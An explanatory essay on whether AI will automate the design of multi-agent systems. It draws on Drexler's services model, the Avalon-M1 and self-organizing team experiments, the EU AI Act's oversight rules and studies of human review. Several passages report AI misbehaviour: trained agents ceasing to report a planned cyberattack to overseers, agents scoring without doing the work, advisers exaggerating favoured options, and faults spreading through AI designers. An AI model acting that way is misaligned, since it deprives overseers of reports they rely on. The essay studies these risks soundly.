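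Experts at a July 2025 workshop disagreed about how likely the more extreme scenarios for automated AI research were, according to *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. In 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at more than 60 percent, as daily.dev's *Import AI 455* reports. He reasons that most progress in AI comes from unglamorous engineering, which AI systems can increasingly do from start to finish. Much integration work is engineering of this kind, so his reasoning supports Drexler's view.

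This argument may not extend to every kind of integration. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research would not be enough to produce superintelligence in every domain. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. A research system can check overnight whether a new training method lowers the error rate, but not whether a multi-agent system will still be easy to change in three years.

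### New design tasks

Even if AI automated every design task that exists today, people might still have design work, because new tasks keep appearing. The labor economist Autor (2024) notes that oncologists, software engineers and patent lawyers did not exist until particular innovations created a need for them. Multi-agent design is a recent example, since nobody had to decide how many subagents a lead agent may launch until lead agents existed.

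*AI Rewards Generalists Who Can Build New Skills*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, applies a similar idea to integration. In many jobs, people become more senior by getting better at combining separate streams of work. The letter predicts that as AI automates the parts that are easiest to verify, people will have room to take on broader roles.

Drexler's best reply is that new tasks went to people in the past because nothing else could learn them. When doctors first needed cancer specialists, they had to train people. A service that develops other services could learn a new design task from a description, and then no person would ever do it. His premises don't quite establish this, because they cover only human tasks, and a task that nobody has done yet isn't clearly one. But they don't imply that the new task would go to people either.

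How many kinds of design task still need people depends on how quickly new kinds appear and how long AI takes to learn each one. Suppose four new kinds appear each month. If AI takes six months to learn each one, people will be doing about 4 × 6 = 24 kinds at any time. If it takes a week, they will be doing about one. In *The Strategic Calculus of AI R&D Automation*, Drexler expects complex integration to shrink from years of human effort to months or weeks of mostly automated exploration, which would shorten the delay. However, faster development may also create new tasks faster. If 40 new kinds appeared each month, people would still be doing 24 even if AI learned each one in 18 days. Drexler doesn't estimate how quickly new design tasks will appear, so we can't tell from his argument which effect will be larger.

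### Services that fit the request but not each other

Suppose the coordinator answers the question about recalled products by combining the existing services. The accounts and court-records services each suit their part of the question, but if they use different calendars, the percentage will be wrong, as it was in the company report.

Better matching wouldn't prevent this, because each similarity score compares the request with one service, not the services with each other. Matching a request against 1,000 services takes 1,000 scores, but those services form 499,500 pairs whose conventions might clash.

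Drexler's model can deal with this in several ways. An embedding can include conditions on a task as well as its subject, and the matching program can apply other criteria, so a developer could make the reporting calendar one of them. Checking whether results agree is also a task, so another service could do it.

AI developers can also pool experience in a way that human designers can't. If a thousand banks use the same system and one of them discovers the calendar mistake, the developer can fix it for all of them. Each bank then has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of being the first to suffer a new kind of error. This is a strong reply for errors that somebody notices, such as a crash or an impossible total. But the calendar mistake produces a believable percentage, so all thousand banks might keep relying on the wrong figure.

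Another possibility is to train the services together. A commenter on Shah's summary imagined a language service that supports a translator, a keyboard corrector and several text classifiers. During training, each of these would send its errors back to the language service, so that the parts would adjust to one another without a person designing every connection. Shah broadly agreed, but warned that the shared representation would be harder to interpret.

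Shah expects AI to develop in roughly this direction. He thinks modular systems will come first for any given task, because they need less computing power, and that well-integrated systems will gradually replace them as computing power, data and model capacity grow. He points to image recognition and language processing, where systems trained as a whole overtook systems that people had built from parts. Drexler replied that unified agents only seem more integrated because their complexity is hidden inside a box. But if Shah is right, human integrators still lose their work, though to the training process rather than to a service that does what a human designer does.

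Drexler argues that a unified agent would be more complex than a collection of services, partly because someone would have to integrate all its functions into one system. Wei Dai, another researcher who commented on the summary, asked why this should add much complexity, when a developer could connect a service that makes plans to one that carries them out, and connect both to the internet. Shah answered that the result wouldn't be a unified agent in Drexler's sense, because no training would have shaped the whole system toward a single goal. That answers the question about agents, but it leaves a problem with Drexler's view of integration. The need for integration counts much against a unified agent only if connecting services is hard, and in that case his collection of services faces much the same difficulty.

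### Human insight and Drexler's revisions

Drexler made one large concession in 2019. Programs could already search for better neural networks, but people had to define the search space, the set of designs a program may try. He expected new search spaces, fundamental innovations in architectures, and the definition of tasks to depend on human insight "for some time to come".

Suppose a program designing a multi-agent system can vary the number of agents from one to ten, choose among three communication patterns and pick one of five prompts. It has 10 × 3 × 5 = 150 designs to test. None of them includes a shared definition of the reporting period, so the program could test them all without fixing the calendar mistake. If a person adds the shared definition as an option, the number of designs doubles to 300 and the program can find one that fixes the mistake. The person did very little of the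 work, but the program couldn't have succeeded without that option.

Language models weakened the concession, because a model that writes code can propose designs that nobody listed in advance. Experiments must determine whether those designs are any good. Drexler did not foresee such models in his 2019 report. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay written more than four years later, faults the report for neglecting foundation models, which are large models that developers train once and then adapt to many uses. According to the essay, the report seemed to imply that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy.

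Drexler revisited his report in 2023 and accepted much of this. He had expected specialized systems to provide specialized services, but a single model could now translate, summarize, write code and answer medical questions. He thought this seriously weakened his argument that unified agents would be too complex, but didn't settle the matter. He still believed the services model fit reality well, because developers were adapting general models to narrower roles. He also thought stable patterns of delegation were closer to current practice than the freely matched services he had described.

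By 2025, Drexler was making stronger claims about automated integration than he had in 2019. He wrote that coordination which once required special engineering skills "becomes an AI task", and that AI-designed architectures would replace human-designed workflows. In his account, large general models would specialize in coordination, while smaller ones supplied detailed knowledge.

Part of his reasoning concerns the computing needed to train a model, which grows with the model's size multiplied by the amount of training text. The best amount of text also grows with size, so the computing needed grows roughly with the square of the size. Training one model with 500 billion adjustable numbers therefore takes about as much computing as training 100 models with 50 billion each, and the 100 smaller models have ten times the total capacity. Others also favor specialization. *Beyond Monoliths* (2025)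 compares relying on one general model to asking a general practitioner to perform brain surgery, and *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) rejects general intelligence as a goal for AI.

More specialists mean more integration work. Drexler expects a feedback loop in which better coordination makes specialization worthwhile, which in turn requires better coordination. Human designers could hardly keep up with this loop. That gives firms a reason to automate integration, but it doesn't show that AI will do it well. Drexler's evidence of progress in industry is thin, because the figures come from an AI-written summary that he did not check. They appear beside a warning not to cite them as facts.

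Drexler calls current integration "fundamentally primitive" in *The Strategic Calculus of AI R&D Automation*, because agents mostly coordinate by sending each other text. He wants models to exchange their internal numerical representations directly. Setting this up currently takes experts months, and he expects automation to cut that to days. An accounts agent might then pass on the context of a revenue figure, including the calendar it uses, without anyone asking for it. But people can't read these representations the way they read text, so a designer would have less evidence for working out why a report was wrong.

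## The case that capable models will need little designed structure

Drexler expects AI to take over the designer's job, but other researchers expect much of that job to disappear, because a capable enough model, or a team of such models, will work out its own arrangement during the task. Asked for a company report, a model would read the request, perhaps start alone, and bring in help if the court records turned out to be long. Nobody would decide in advance that the report needs a lead agent and three researchers.

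### Why learned structure might win

The best-known argument for this view comes from Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton reviewed 70 years of AI research and found the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helped at first. Then general methods that could use much more computing power, mainly search and learning, overtook those programs.

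Sutton's lesson extends easily to multi-agent systems, though he wasn't writing about them. The rules that Anthropic's engineers wrote about how many agents a query needs are the kind of human knowledge he described. A model that had practiced on thousands of queries might learn better rules, with more exceptions than an engineer would think to write down.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, made a related argument in 2016 in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool AI gives answers or advice, while an agent acts. Branwen argued that agents would win commercially, because waiting for a person to approve each step is slow, and that they would also be more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to look at, how long to think and what to try next, and choosing well improves its results. In a pipeline with fixed steps, the designer has already made those choices without seeing the task.

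Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, applied similar reasoning to Drexler's proposal in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). Ngo thinks many complex tasks don't split neatly into parts, and gives writing that essay as an example. It required a general impression of Drexler's ideas, which Ngo kept revising while writing, and it is hard to see how one service could hold the impression while another wrote the text. Ngo accepts that advanced AI may be modular, but expects that having people specify what each module does and how it connects to the others would be very uncompetitive with letting training determine both.

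None of this shows whether a single model or a team that arranges itself will prevail. The historical pattern is also less clear-cut than it sounds, because the networks that won at image recognition kept convolution, a human-chosen structure that applies the same detector to every part of an image.

### Training a model to run a team

Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a language model to set up and run its own organization. Copies of the same model fill every position. One copy, called the CEO, receives the task, and the training works like this:

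1. The CEO learns how many specialists it may hire, up to eight. It decides how many it wants, writes a role for each and chooses their tools. It can hire and fire later.
2. The agents work at the same time, with shared files and a message board, until the CEO finishes or time runs out.
3. The training procedure adds up all the rewards that any of the agents earned, for example for the share of tests that their program passes.
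4. It compares 16 attempts at the same task with one another.
5. If an attempt did better than the group's average, training makes every choice by every agent in that attempt slightly more likely. If it did worse, training makes them all less likely.

Suppose the 16 attempts pass 50 percent of the tests on average and one passes 70 percent. Training then reinforces the CEO's hiring plan in that attempt, the code the specialists wrote, and any pointless messages they sent.

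That last part is the credit problem. If the company-research system were trained this way and reported the wrong settlement percentage, the low score would count equally against all four agents, including the product agent, which had nothing to do with the mistake. The developers of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, avoid this by training only the orchestrator and leaving its subagents unchanged. Other methods estimate what the score would have been without a given agent. Zarov and colleagues instead rely on a large number of attempts. A pointless message should appear about equally often in good and bad attempts, so its effects roughly cancel, while a useful check appears more often in the good ones. They are unsure that this would work for hundreds of agents.

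The score also doesn't reward working in parallel, because one agent can score as high as nine that finish much sooner. Each attempt therefore had a time limit, which rose from two hours to just over five during training.

The organizations changed in ways that nobody had specified. At first, 71 percent of the CEO's plans for software-building tasks split the program into components and gave one to each specialist. By the end this fell to 36 percent, while plans in which one agent built the program and others tested and reviewed it rose from 22 to 49 percent. Lead engineers went from about 1 percent of hires to 11 percent. They wrote more of the program than anyone else and spent only 6.5 percent of their actions on coordination, compared with 31 percent for the other specialists. Human software teams have used this arrangement too, and Zarov and colleagues acknowledge that the model may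 have picked up the idea from human writing.

The trained organizations did better than a single agent on 12 of 16 benchmarks. With up to eight specialists, the score on a set of very hard mathematical proofs rose from 23.8 to 39.0 percent, and the score on professional work rose from 21.4 to 37.0 percent. On command-line tasks, the score fell from 48.3 to 41.6 percent.

Most of the improvement came from using more computing. When a single agent had to write as much as the whole organization before it could answer, it recovered about four fifths of the gain on the benchmarks where the organization had won. Repeated sampling, which means running the same model several times on a problem and choosing one answer, came within a point of the organization on average. The organization's clearer advantage was speed. It was about three times as fast as the single agent that had to keep writing, and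 nearly twice as fast as eight separate attempts. A user who can wait may therefore have little reason to use an organization, which supports the view that structure matters less than it seems.

Very capable models may not need this training. Zarov and colleagues cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, in which a hundred agents received only messaging tools. On formal mathematics, about a dozen became intermediate leaders. On a different task, agents running the same model kept a flat organization.

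### Teams that write their own working rules

A team can also learn to organize itself without any change to its models. In *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together*, Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) gave a team of three models (o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3) 15 competition math problems to practice on. At first, the models solved each problem separately, debated for two rounds and voted. After each attempt, o3-mini read the transcript and proposed changes to this procedure, such as a new role or an extra round of checking. If a changed procedure solved the problem, the team tried it on five others. The ten procedures that worked best together then stayed fixed for all later tests. On each new problem, the team ran all ten, and o3-mini picked the answer with the strongest written support.

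One of the procedures handles DeepSeek-V3's unusual solutions, which sometimes covered cases that the other two models had missed but also contained errors. The team kept those solutions as a source of ideas and had the other two models check the disputed steps without DeepSeek-V3.

These are the average scores on five sets of mathematics and physics problems:

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
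| Best single member | 48.8% |
| Ten answers from the best member, then a vote | 55.4% |
| Three copies of o3-mini using the learned procedures | 56.0% |
| o3-mini playing every role itself, with similar computing | 58.7% |
| Perfect choice among the members' separate answers | 59.0% |
| The team of three different models | 66.7% |

The team beat even a perfect choice among its members' separate answers, so it solved some problems that none of them had solved alone. On one, all three started with a wrong answer. o3-mini had the right method but miscounted, DeepSeek-V3 corrected the count, and Claude Sonnet 4 checked the correction. (The team did have more chances, since it made ten attempts per problem. The fairer comparison is with o3-mini playing every role, and the team won that by eight points.)

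The learned procedures did little for three copies of one model, which barely beat a vote among ten answers. Most of the advantage seems to depend on combining different models, and the researchers chose which ones to combine. They also chose older models because stronger ones already solve nearly all the problems in several of these tests, so a single strong model might do well on those tests with no organization.

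A second team, working on scientific knowledge and logic, improved much less, scoring 72.8 percent against 72.1 for a single member playing every role. At least one of the team's attempts was correct on 87.9 percent of the problems, but it often failed to recognize the right answer. Across all eight sets of problems, Pappu and colleagues found that teams gained most where outside models could easily tell correct from incorrect reasoning. Such a team would struggle with the accounting-year mistake, because the wrong percentage looks as plausible as the right one.

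### When a team helps

If structure is becoming unnecessary, a single agent should do as well as a team on more and more tasks. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of model, task and organization, with similar computing budgets. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team: agents that work separately and have their answers joined together, agents under an orchestrator, agents that debate as equals, and a mixture of orchestrator and direct discussion. The results for teams with an orchestrator varied enormously:

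| Task | Single agent's score | Relative change with an orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents, because one can read the regulatory filings while another follows the news, but Minecraft planning is not. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted it. A team split these steps among three agents and used much of its budget on messages. Averaged over all the tasks and all four kinds of team, the effect of using a team instead of a single agent was almost exactly zero.

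Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that adding agents tends to hurt once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 percent of a task's cases. A strong agent leaves fewer failures to fix, while a team still has the overhead of exchanging messages. The rule correctly predicted whether the best team would beat a single agent in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. But the pattern behind the threshold is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for all the results coming from only six benchmarks. The command-line tasks also show that an orchestrator doesn't always help when a single agent is weak.

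Even if the rule is right, teams of agents won't necessarily disappear. Better models will pass 45 percent on today's tasks, but people will also give them harder ones. A bank whose single agent can write a reliable company report may next want a daily review of all its 4,000 borrowers, which a single agent might do badly.

Later results differ on how often teams help, partly because the tests hold different things equal between teams and single agents. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) ran about 7,950 simulated customer-service conversations with a limit on how much each system could write. The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of 13 valid comparisons and tied in the other. In the two cases where the 45 percent rule predicted a benefit, the team lost by 13 and 22 points. But the team was poorly built. Its planner never saw the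 descriptions of the tools that another agent had to use, and that agent exactly followed only about a quarter of the planner's orders to change the database. The experiment supports the claim that bad structure is worse than none more strongly than the claim that a good team would have lost.

Much larger teams have done well when time, rather than computing, is the limit. In *Agensh* (2026), agents that organized themselves had six hours to reproduce complex software. One agent passed 19.31 percent of the tests on average, eight passed 20.68 percent, and 128 passed 28.78 percent. A team of 128 can use far more computing in six hours than one agent can, so these results don't contradict the finding that teams often waste a fixed computing budget.

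Kim and colleagues found that doubling the size of a team roughly tripled the number of turns it took, and they concluded that beyond three or four agents, a fixed budget leaves each one too little for reasoning. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) casts doubt on that limit. It attributes such losses to letting agents read an unlimited number of messages. Results from its own system, which avoids this, kept improving up to 128 agents without any central ranking of messages. However, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams building applications used the fewest tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per agent at a size of about eight. How a team is organized may matter less than Kim's results suggest, but somebody still has to design the communication system well.

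None of these later studies repeats Kim's full comparison with the strongest models of late 2026, so it is unclear whether the threshold is still near 45 percent.

### Design moves into training

The CEO in *Avalon-M1* makes several decisions that a human designer used to make, including how to divide the work and which tools each agent gets. But before training began, people built the message board, put a CEO at the top, selected 147 training environments and decided what to reward. They also penalized the CEO for hiring fewer specialists than its budget allowed, so the model's habit of building teams is poor evidence that teams are the best arrangement.

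Choosing the rewards is hard. Zarov and colleagues had trouble with nearly all the environments they took from other developers, because tasks were incomplete or agents could score well without doing the work. If a company-research system were rewarded during training for reports that match its agents' notes, the wrong settlement percentage would earn a reward because it matches the notes, and training would make the mistake more common.

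Agents may also stop doing things that training doesn't reward. In a simulated test, other agents pressed the trained agents to join a cyberattack. The trained agents refused throughout training, but they gradually stopped telling the people in charge about the plan. An agent reported it in 77 percent of runs early in training and in none by the end. Zarov and colleagues suspect that the reports stopped because training never rewarded reporting to outsiders, but they didn't test that explanation.

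Moving design into training could still put many designers out of work. Every company that uses a hand-built system needs someone to divide up the tasks, but a model that can do this itself needs to be trained only once, and thousands of companies can then use it. The remaining designers would mostly work for the few firms that train such models.

People may also continue to do the top-level organizing on very large projects. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents at once in the group that proved its result on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids. Agents could message others in their group, but according to Zarov and colleagues, researchers chose which version of the problem each group worked on, moved agents between problems and passed insights from one group to another.

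Some of the work that has moved into training is already automatic. *Avalon-M1* chooses its own practice environments, favoring those where scores are changing quickly. The chance of choosing an environment is proportional to e^(|*g*|/0.1), where *g* tracks the recent trend in its scores. If *g* is 0.2 in one environment and 0.1 in another, the program picks the first about 2.7 times as often. A different language model grades the tasks that have no simple test.

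*Automated Stateful Specialization for Adaptive Agent Systems* (Vu, Ayyanar and colleagues, 2026) automates more of the team's design. A language model invents specialists, combines the better ones and lets them build up a memory of past work. For each new question, a small trained program then decides whether to keep the current team or have it redesigned. The system averaged 69.6 percent across five benchmarks, compared with 68.4 for the best other automated method and 65.3 for the plain model. People still supplied practice questions with known answers and the basic reasoning methods that the specialists start from.

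In each of these systems, people handed over one layer of design and kept the layer above it. The experiments give no reason to think this has to stop at any particular layer, and a model that can write software can also write training environments and graders. Ngo expected competition to lead people to hand over more, and argued that a company has no reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on the AI's strategy. The same would apply to a person who selects training tasks. But none of these studies compared people's choices of tasks and rewards with those a model would have made.

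## The case that people remain to set goals and carry responsibility

Zarov and colleagues chose the rewards for the teams they trained, and a future model might choose better ones. But many people think that however good the engineering became, humans would still have to decide what a system is for and who answers for the harm it does. Some add that people should review AI's designs for as long as AI can't be fully trusted. Any one of these arguments could hold even if the others failed.

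### Purposes and trade-offs

Suppose a bank wants its company reports to warn of serious legal trouble. An AI designer builds three versions of the research system and tests them on the same past borrowers:

| Version | Troubled firms missed | Sound firms wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 12 |
| B | 5 | 3 |
| C | 6 | 14 |

The designer can discard C without asking anybody, because A and B both make fewer errors of each kind. Choosing between A and B is harder. A misses three fewer troubled firms but wrongly flags nine more sound ones, so it is better only if a miss is more than three times as bad as a false alarm. More testing would make the counts more exact, but it wouldn't settle how bad each kind of error is. The bank loses money on a bad loan, while a wrongly flagged firm loses a loan it deserved, so the bank and the firm would probably disagree about which error is worse.

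Drexler argues that people's preferences may not fit any known or consistent formula. He therefore wants AI systems to present options with different costs, benefits and risks, leaving out any option that is worse than another in every respect. He sees finding out what people want as part of the design work, so consulting them doesn't hinder it.

Consulting people only at the start may not be enough. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer, and it lists users' "subjective and changing correctness criteria" among the difficulties of checking the agent's work. For example, a bank might realize how much false alarms matter to it only after one drives away a good customer.

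If this argument is right, people will have a lasting role, but not necessarily a technical one. The bank's managers and borrowers can say which errors matter to them without knowing what an orchestrator is.

### Someone to answer for the result

If a wrong percentage in a company's report leads a bank to refuse it a loan, the company may want an explanation, a correction or compensation. A language model has no money to pay damages and no professional license to lose, so someone else has to take responsibility for the report.

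The person who takes responsibility may have done very little of the work. *More Effort or a Different Model* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) studied how AI code reviewers handle fixes that look right but are wrong. According to the acknowledgments, an AI agent wrote the analysis scripts, computed every statistic, drew the figures and drafted the paper. For one of the research questions, AI models also classified the reviews, and no person checked those classifications. Shen, Zhang and Wang reviewed the analysis and the text, and they "take full responsibility" for the content. Readers know who is responsible for a mistake, but that doesn't make mistakes less likely in the classifications that no person checked.

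### Faults that spread

The safety argument concerns alignment, which means getting an AI system to do what the people responsible for it intend. Developers can't yet do this reliably. A hidden fault in a single agent may spoil one report, but an AI designer with a hidden fault can build it into every system it makes and into the tests that should catch it. If it designs 500 research systems and each writes 20 reports a day, one bad instruction copied into all of them affects 10,000 reports a day. If it also designs its own successor, the fault may carry over.

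Ordinary mistakes can spread in the same way. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) examined automation scripts from three AI platforms, of the kind a non-expert might request. Every script had security flaws that its user would have had no reason to suspect. The study also cites earlier work that found only minimal differences in security among nine models, so a second model could easily repeat the first one's mistakes. However, the reviewer that found the flaws was itself an AI system, so AI can evidently find some faults that a non-expert would miss.

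This argument holds only while human reviewers catch faults that machines miss, so it doesn't show that people will always be needed. It will weaken if alignment improves or AI reviewers become good enough.

### Which decisions people can keep

Having a person approve everything would be slow, and competition may push firms to stop doing it. Drexler's 2019 report describes how people might keep control without causing much delay.

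Suppose an AI designer can test a new version of the research system every ten minutes, or 144 versions a day. If an engineer takes an hour to approve each version before the next test begins, the designer can test only about 20 a day, even with engineers on duty all night. Drexler calls this kind of involvement participation, because the person acts inside the development loop and can hold it up. Guidance and monitoring do not have to slow the loop. Guidance means setting objectives and assessing results, which an engineer could do by choosing the scoring rules in advance and looking at the scores each evening. Monitoring means watching, for example, information flows, resource use and what the new components can do, so that someone can step in if something looks dangerous.

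However, Drexler makes this argument about basic AI technology, such as training methods, which needn't affect the outside world until somebody builds an application with it. He expects many applications to need repeated rounds of work with people. A bank's research system is an application, so the argument doesn't show that people could oversee its design without slowing it down. Staying outside the loop also makes it harder to keep up, because the engineer who checks each evening has up to 144 new versions to understand.

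Drexler also distinguishes tactical decisions from strategic ones. In tactical decisions, such as guiding a missile or trading shares, a person may lose simply by being slow, so there is pressure to give machines direct control. Strategic decisions have higher stakes and less urgency, so quality matters more than speed, and it is often unclear what would count as the best result. For the bank, whether to retry a failed search is a tactical decision, while whether to lend to firms with pending lawsuits is a strategic one.

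People can use AI's strategic ability and still make the decisions themselves, because a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. Drexler thinks this holds even when events move fast. US nuclear strategy, for example, provides for an immediate response, but American planners have revised it over decades. A leader with very little time could scan a list of good options and choose by instinct.

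He concludes that senior decision-makers will probably keep their authority, because the higher the decision, the more they would risk and the less they would gain by handing it over. He allows that more powerful people might remove leaders they no longer trust.

One difficulty is that whoever writes the list of options strongly influences the choice. A bank that sees only versions A and C will pick A. An AI adviser might also exaggerate the merits of the option it favors if its developers score it in a way that rewards doing so. Suppose a plan would earn the bank $10 million, and the bank has a 50 percent chance of adopting it after hearing honest advice. An adviser scored on expected earnings gets 0.5 × 10 = 5. If it exaggerates until the chance is 90 percent, it gets 9. Drexler proposes scoring advice on what the plan would achieve if the bank adopted it. The score is then 10 however likely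 adoption is, so exaggerating doesn't raise it. He warns that competition may still favor advisers whose advice is appealing rather than good.

His prediction also covers only a small number of people. A bank's board could make every strategic decision even if the bank employed nobody to design its multi-agent systems.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union has made human oversight a legal duty for AI systems that its AI Act classes as high-risk. Multi-agent systems fall under it only if they belong to that class. According to the legal text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design these systems so that "natural persons", meaning human beings and not companies, can effectively oversee them during use. The purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must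 be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for malfunctions;
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe stop.

The organization that uses the system must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. For remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, Article 14 generally requires at least two qualified people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

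These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems just before they were due to start on August 2, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* by the law firm White & Case. The rules will now start on December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and on August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI inside regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

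Articles 14 and 26 require human supervisors and regulate what a design must allow people to do, but neither specifies who or what must produce the design. The Act's definition of a provider, which appears on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* page, includes a "natural or legal person" that develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. A company is a legal person, so it could have an AI design the whole research system and answer for the result as a company.

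The duty may still limit which designs are acceptable. Drexler has suggested that agents exchange their internal numerical representations, which people can't read. A supervisor would struggle to interpret such a system's output or notice a malfunction, so a company might have to choose a slower design that people can follow. But an AI could produce that design too, once someone specified the requirement.

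### Approval without design

A person who only states a multi-agent system's purpose and approves the result leaves most of the seven design decisions to the AI. That person hasn't designed the system, just as a homeowner who approves an architect's drawings hasn't designed the house. One approver might be enough for dozens of systems.

AI may also reduce the number of approvals people need to give. Drexler suggests training models to predict what people would approve of. Training material could include news, fiction, advice columns, legal codes, moral philosophy, and contests in which people try to fool the model with difficult cases. A system could then consult a person only when it predicts that people would care about a choice but can't predict what they would want. If an AI designing a system faces 1,000 choices and can settle 950 without asking, people will answer 50 questions, or perhaps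 five with better predictions.

A commercial product already replaces many consultations with an automated check. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how the company's programming agent used to ask users for permission before it acted. In auto mode, a program called a classifier sorts each action as safe or risky instead. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. The classifier screens mainly for harmful actions, so it is narrower than the model of approval that Drexler had in mind.

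Predicting approval is different from obtaining it. A pollster who could forecast every election still couldn't appoint the winner, because the winner's authority comes from the votes. Someone also has to decide whose approval the model should predict, since the bank and the wrongly flagged firm disagree. Drexler himself thinks the criteria may be fairly simple for self-driving cars but intractable for tasks with broad effects on human affairs. People could therefore leave most routine questions to models of approval and still have to choose between versions A and B themselves.

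### How well people review AI's work

Article 14 and the safety argument both rely on supervisors noticing when something is wrong. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 36 people who had at least basic Python programming skills. Each used a coding agent on six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the supplied checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a hidden defect in the other two. Participants knew the checks covered only basic functions. They could read the code, edit it, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

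They fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39 percent. Most of them looked for problems, but not always in a way that could have found the defect:

| What participants did | Cases, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked anything beyond the supplied checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect from that evidence | 30 |
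| Went on to fix it | 26 |

They fixed the other two without a targeted test. In one task, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them from a customer's bill. Running the supplied example again might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Repeating the division in the company report likewise wouldn't reveal the accounting-year mistake.

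People who missed a defect rarely suspected it. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Participants did improve with practice or feedback. They fixed 28 percent of defects in the first round and 51 percent in the second, after Dissanayake and colleagues had shown them their earlier results. Seeing the agent fail may also have made them more careful for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it could easily change in a larger experiment.

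The researchers planted the defects, and the success rate varied from 8 to 75 percent between tasks, so the 39 percent doesn't estimate how well professionals review real software. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most experiments on oversight use artificial tasks of this sort. Still, errors get past qualified people in real work. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a legal case in which neither the lawyer nor the trial court caught citations to nonexistent decisions in the lawyer's filing, and the court relied on them in an order that was later thrown out on appeal. The lawyer's responsibility for the filing wasn't enough to ensure a proper check.

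Better explanations don't necessarily solve this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, a new display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but their accuracy hardly changed. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) asked 111 master's students and 14 professionals to choose between pairs of security fixes. Apart from correctness, reviewers favored fixes that came with a clear explanation of how they removed the flaw. Some switched their choice when the researchers told them that a person had written the other fix, although AI had written both. An AI designer that explains itself well might win approval for reasons largely unrelated to the quality of its design.

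Large teams of agents can also produce more than people can examine, and approval then becomes a reflex. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this oversight saturation. Anthropic measured something close to it with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command, and 13.6 percent of testers refused it. Refusals fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The auto-mode classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The difference is too large to dismiss just because Anthropic sells the product that did better.

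Some AI-written work may get no human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61 percent of 33,596 code changes that AI agents proposed on the software-sharing site GitHub. AI was often the only reviewer of the rest. But AI authorship doesn't seem to explain the missing reviews. In projects that received changes from both people and agents, 35 percent of the human changes had no review, compared with 29 percent of the agents' changes. When people do review AI-written code, they may discuss it more. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that human reviewers exchanged 11.8 percent more rounds of comments on it than on human-written code.

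Mitchell and colleagues argue that neither testing agents beforehand nor reviewing their finished output will catch enough errors, so people need to supervise agents while they work. Anthropic's experiment suggests that having agents ask for permission at every step works badly, and the company's usage data suggest that having people review plans works better. Users of its programming agent approve 97 percent of requests to take a single action but reject 39 percent of the plans it submits. The rejections suggest that people are reading the plans, though they don't prove good judgment. Reviewing plans also fits Drexler's view that people should keep the strategic decisions and leave the tactical ones to machines.

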